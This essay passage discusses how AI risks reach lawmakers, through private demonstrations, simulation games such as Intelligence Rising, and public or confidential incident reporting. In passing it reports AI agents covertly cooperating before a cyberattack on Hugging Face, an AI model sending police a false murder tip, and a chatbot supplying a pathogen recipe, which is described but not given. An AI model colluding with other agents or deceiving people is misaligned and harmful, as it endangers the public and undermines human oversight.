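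The dispute had little to do with racing between companies, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gained an advantage over the other. But it shows that one government can close a confidential channel to another without changing any law or announcing anything. Britain lost several weeks in which it could have used the newest models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Ding's model treats defenders as one group, but they work for different countries. Nothing suggests the public would have heard about the White House's request if someone hadn't told a journalist.

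### Showing legislators in private

A demonstration for officials is a middle option between a confidential report and a public launch. It shows lawmakers what a system can do but reveals little or nothing to competitors and investors.

In the spring of 2023, as Bloomberg later reported, the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande took a small box of test tubes to the White House. The tubes held ingredients that someone could have assembled into a dangerous pathogen, and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe. President Biden's executive order that October included measures on screening purchases of synthetic DNA. The demonstration gave officials a concrete example of the risk and may have influenced the order, but specialists had been recommending such screening for years.

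Legislators have also shown AI to each other. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing at which Sam Altman testified by playing a software clone of his own voice reading a text written by ChatGPT. The opening was effective, but Congress still passed no general law on AI. Jack Clark's years of tutorials for congressional aides did not lead to one either.

A simulation can show people what might happen as well as what a model can do now. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game, designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, in which players act as governments and companies competing to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that the organisers ran between 2020 and 2024. Their impression is that the game has made players more aware of how complex and uncertain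 AI governance is, but they left the evaluation of its effects on participants to a separate study.

They also concluded that informing or lobbying people is not enough to change how companies and governments develop AI. That agrees with the survey of local US officials, whose support for regulation rose after ChatGPT while their opinions on particular policies barely changed. A private demonstration may persuade a senator that there is a problem, but it does less to create the voters, victims or donors who would make the senator act. Colleagues who didn't see the demonstration also have only the senator's account of it.

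A better test would be to show a demonstration to a randomly chosen half of a group of undecided legislators, then compare how the two halves vote over the next year. Changes in what the legislators say right after the demonstration would be much weaker evidence.

### The case against secrecy

Public disclosure lets people demand rules for problems they would otherwise not know about. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that after more details came out about the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat. Had OpenAI told only an agency, the agency might have dealt with it well, but nobody in Congress would have had a reason to ask about it. Public disclosure can also lead to further disclosure. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting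 misalignment and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

The government can also keep its own standards secret. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it. There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since publishing a test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished standard is strict, or whether officials apply it equally to a company they like and one they are fighting. Unequal treatment is a plausible worry, given the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic.

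Officials who hear only from companies may come to see things as the companies do. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players acting as technology firms generally stressed safety when they spoke to governments and often neglected it internally. A game is weak evidence about real firms, but a government that depends on voluntary reports sees only what firms choose to show. An agency that needs a developer's goodwill to get access to the developer's next model, as Britain's institute does, also has a reason to soften what it says about the last one.

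Some of this closeness is already official policy. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set up a body to write their own safety and security standards. The Next Web reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Self-regulation can work when companies would lose business by cheating and somebody can catch them, but customers and journalists cannot do that if the reports are secret.

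Confidential reports can lead to government action rather than a private accommodation. Amazon's private warning about Claude Fable 5 led to the export directive within three days of the model's release, and a public campaign would probably have taken longer. But outsiders had little evidence to judge how serious the weakness was.

A developer can tell different people at different times. The finder of a software flaw privately warns the software's maker, sets a deadline, and publishes when the flaw is fixed or the deadline passes. Anthropic did something similar in April when it published digital fingerprints of flaws that it could not yet describe. With the visa applications, it told the affected department first and the public a day later, which seems about right.

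Anthropic handled another case less well. In July one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the company did not notify them until early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, though most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the problem. A reporting deadline cannot shorten the time a company takes to discover a problem.

Disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities is harder to schedule than disclosure of software flaws, because there may be no patch that makes it safe. A fixed date would have to trigger disclosure instead. California has a modest version of this in SB 53, which requires the state's emergency services office to publish an anonymized summary of reported incidents each year, starting in 2027.
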